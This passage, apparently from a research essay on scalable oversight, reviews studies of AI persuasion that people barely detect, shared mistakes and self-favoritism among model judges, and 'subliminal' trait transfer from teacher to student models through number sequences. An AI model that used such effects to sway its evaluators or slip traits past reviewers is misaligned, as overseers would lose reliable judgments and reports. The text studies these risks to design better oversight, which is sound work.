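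Later work suggests that the problem doesn't depend on training for approval. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, participants trusted wrong answers that nobody had optimized to fool them. Training for approval probably strengthens an existing tendency.

### What experiments on persuasion add

Persuasion experiments have used much newer models and many more people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. AI systems and human persuaders argued for set positions, mostly on British policy, in text chats that lasted a median of 14 minutes in the first experiment. Across the first two experiments, the AI moved people's agreement about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat on a neutral topic. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it about 8 points in the first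 experiment. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. It also made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the experimenters limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

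Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making inaccurate claims. The correlation between the share of inaccurate claims and participants' sense that the other party had lied or made things up was only 0.05. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated with feeling that one had learned a lot as accurate claims were. An evaluation assistant that writes a long report full of small mistakes could therefore leave a user feeling well informed. Limiting the report's length might help, although the restricted AI still persuaded people as well as the practiced debaters did.

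These experiments don't measure how far an honest assistant shifts a user's verdicts, because the experimenters told the AI to persuade, whereas a developer would tell an assistant to inform. Most of the topics had no known right answer, so a change of mind wasn't necessarily a mistake. The participants were also discussing a policy with a stranger, not checking work for errors. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that AI systems could influence the people who audit them, but they didn't test it. Their results show that current models can change people's opinions a lot without the people noticing falsehoods. Whether an assistant does this depends on what its training rewarded.

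The effects also faded, with one shift falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This is reassuring about the user's lasting views but not about recursive reward modeling, because the reward model learns from the judgment the user gives at the time. A user who later returned to their old opinion would still have trained an agent on the shifted one, and that agent might be the assistant in their next session.

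### Mistakes that models share

A second assistant helps only as far as its mistakes differ from the first one's. Researchers can measure the overlap by comparing how often two models are right or wrong together with how often they would be by chance. If *o* is the observed rate and *e* the rate expected by chance, then the error consistency is

κ = (*o* − *e*)/(1 − *e*).

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so *e*, the agreement expected by chance, is 82%. If they are instead both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, then κ = (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5% of questions, so the second model misses 55% of the first one's mistakes, compared with 10% if their mistakes were independent.

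Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the models' confidence. They applied it to 130 language models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. Another company's model may therefore become less useful for finding mistakes as they become rarer and harder for people to spot.

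Panickssery and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both found in 2024 that language models favor their own outputs. Goel and colleagues found that using a different model as the judge isn't enough to fix this, because judges also favor models that resemble them. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's written answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. All nine judges in the study showed this favoritism after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

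In weak-to-strong training, where a weaker model trains a stronger one, the stronger model also tended to improve more on tasks where the two had initially made different mistakes. All these results are correlations from multiple-choice tests of models that are now old. Still, they suggest choosing an assistant that doesn't resemble the agent it helps to judge. The 2018 proposal's option of training the agents jointly with shared parameters would make them more alike.

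Models can also pass on traits in ways that no reader could detect. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a language model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with an animal such as cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that the student sometimes acquired the obsession, even opening a reply with "Purrfect!" According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), this works only if developers made both teacher and student by further training the same base model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can pick up a related trait more strongly than the one the teacher had, so a test for the original trait alone could miss the effect.

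Researchers disagree about how general this is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in models trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its method. The effect also appeared in small open models from two other developers.

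In recursive reward modeling, the next agent learns from a person's verdicts. A person's choice between two novels carries much less of the assistant's style than thousands of number sequences the assistant wrote, so most hidden patterns would probably not reach the next agent. The risk is higher where developers replace the person with automatic labels or train new agents on the assistant's own text. Having someone read the data first wouldn't remove this risk, but using different base models for the assistants and agents should, if Cloud and colleagues' condition holds.

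### Help that made people more accurate

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from the factual-accuracy study by Jain and colleagues. They built an AI fact-checker that judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, well above the human raters' accuracy. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unassisted people was right 71.3% of the time. They asked whether the fact-checker could still help people judge these sentences, despite being less accurate than people on them.

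The AI fact-checker helped raters as long as they didn't see its verdict. Raters who saw only its search results and the quotations it had selected were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for individual raters without help. On sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%. On sentences it had misjudged, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, so its errors did not measurably reduce their accuracy.

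Raters who also saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict were even more accurate when it was right, at 86%, but significantly less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. The two effects roughly canceled, so average accuracy showed no clear change, but these raters made more of the same mistakes as the fact-checker. Raters marked each sentence either accurate or inaccurate, so anyone who misjudged a sentence that the fact-checker had also misjudged was agreeing with it. Seeing only the quotations did not increase these shared mistakes.

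In a further round, Jain and colleagues collected several ratings per sentence from people who saw the quotations. They used the majority verdict where the fact-checker's confidence was low and the fact-checker's verdict elsewhere. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% when the people had no help and 87.7% for the fact-checker alone.

By a later round, the raters had become better at the task, and the quotations no longer helped them. The version with the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate overall. Developers therefore can't test a form of help once and rely on it at every later level, because the user's skill and the assistant both change.

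Other positive results are harder to interpret. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could question a language model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that on factual questions, people who continued past one exchange were less likely to answer correctly. They suspect that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. This strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, but it doesn't require them to evaluate what the model says. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review of 106 experiments found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone, although the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear difference.

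Jain and colleagues' result is a good reason to build assistants that show evidence instead of giving verdicts. It applies best to tasks where people can check the evidence independently, such as a quotation from a website. For a novel, the assistant would select passages as evidence, and its selection could favor tidy plots even if every passage were genuine.

### Testing on answers that arrive later

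In experiments with known answers, the answer may be in the assistant's training data, or participants may be able to look it up. Tasks whose answers don't exist yet avoid both problems. For example, experienced programmers could predict which of 400 proposed changes to working software will cause a failure within six months. The experimenters would randomly assign each programmer to work alone or with one of two assistants, built by different developers on different base models. Each assistant should come in two versions, one that presents evidence and one that also gives a verdict.

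After six months, the experimenters would look at how many mistakes the programmers had made and which ones. Suppose that programmers working alone had approved 30% of the changes that later failed, and those using the first assistant had approved 42%. If most of the additional mistakes involved changes with fluent explanations, the assistant has pushed people toward approving such changes. Before the results came in, each programmer would also estimate what share of their verdicts the assistant had changed. If they said 2% and a comparison with the unassisted group showed at least 15%, most of the influence went unnoticed.

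The second assistant would show whether the bias is specific to one model or shared across models. Some changes are hard for everyone, so two programmers working alone might both be wrong about 8% of them. If the figure were 14% for two programmers with the same assistant and 9% for two with different assistants, most of the additional shared error would come from the particular assistant, and developers could reduce it by mixing model families. If the figure for different assistants were 13%, the two families would share most of their bias, and mixing them would help little. Goel and colleagues' results make the second outcome more likely for capable models, even if their developers work independently.

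The method only works for questions that later events settle. No later event will show how a novel should have ended, so experimenters would have to compare users' preference for tidy endings with what the same users say after reading the books in full. The delay also matters for software, because within six months developers could train several more levels on judgments whose bias nobody has measured yet.
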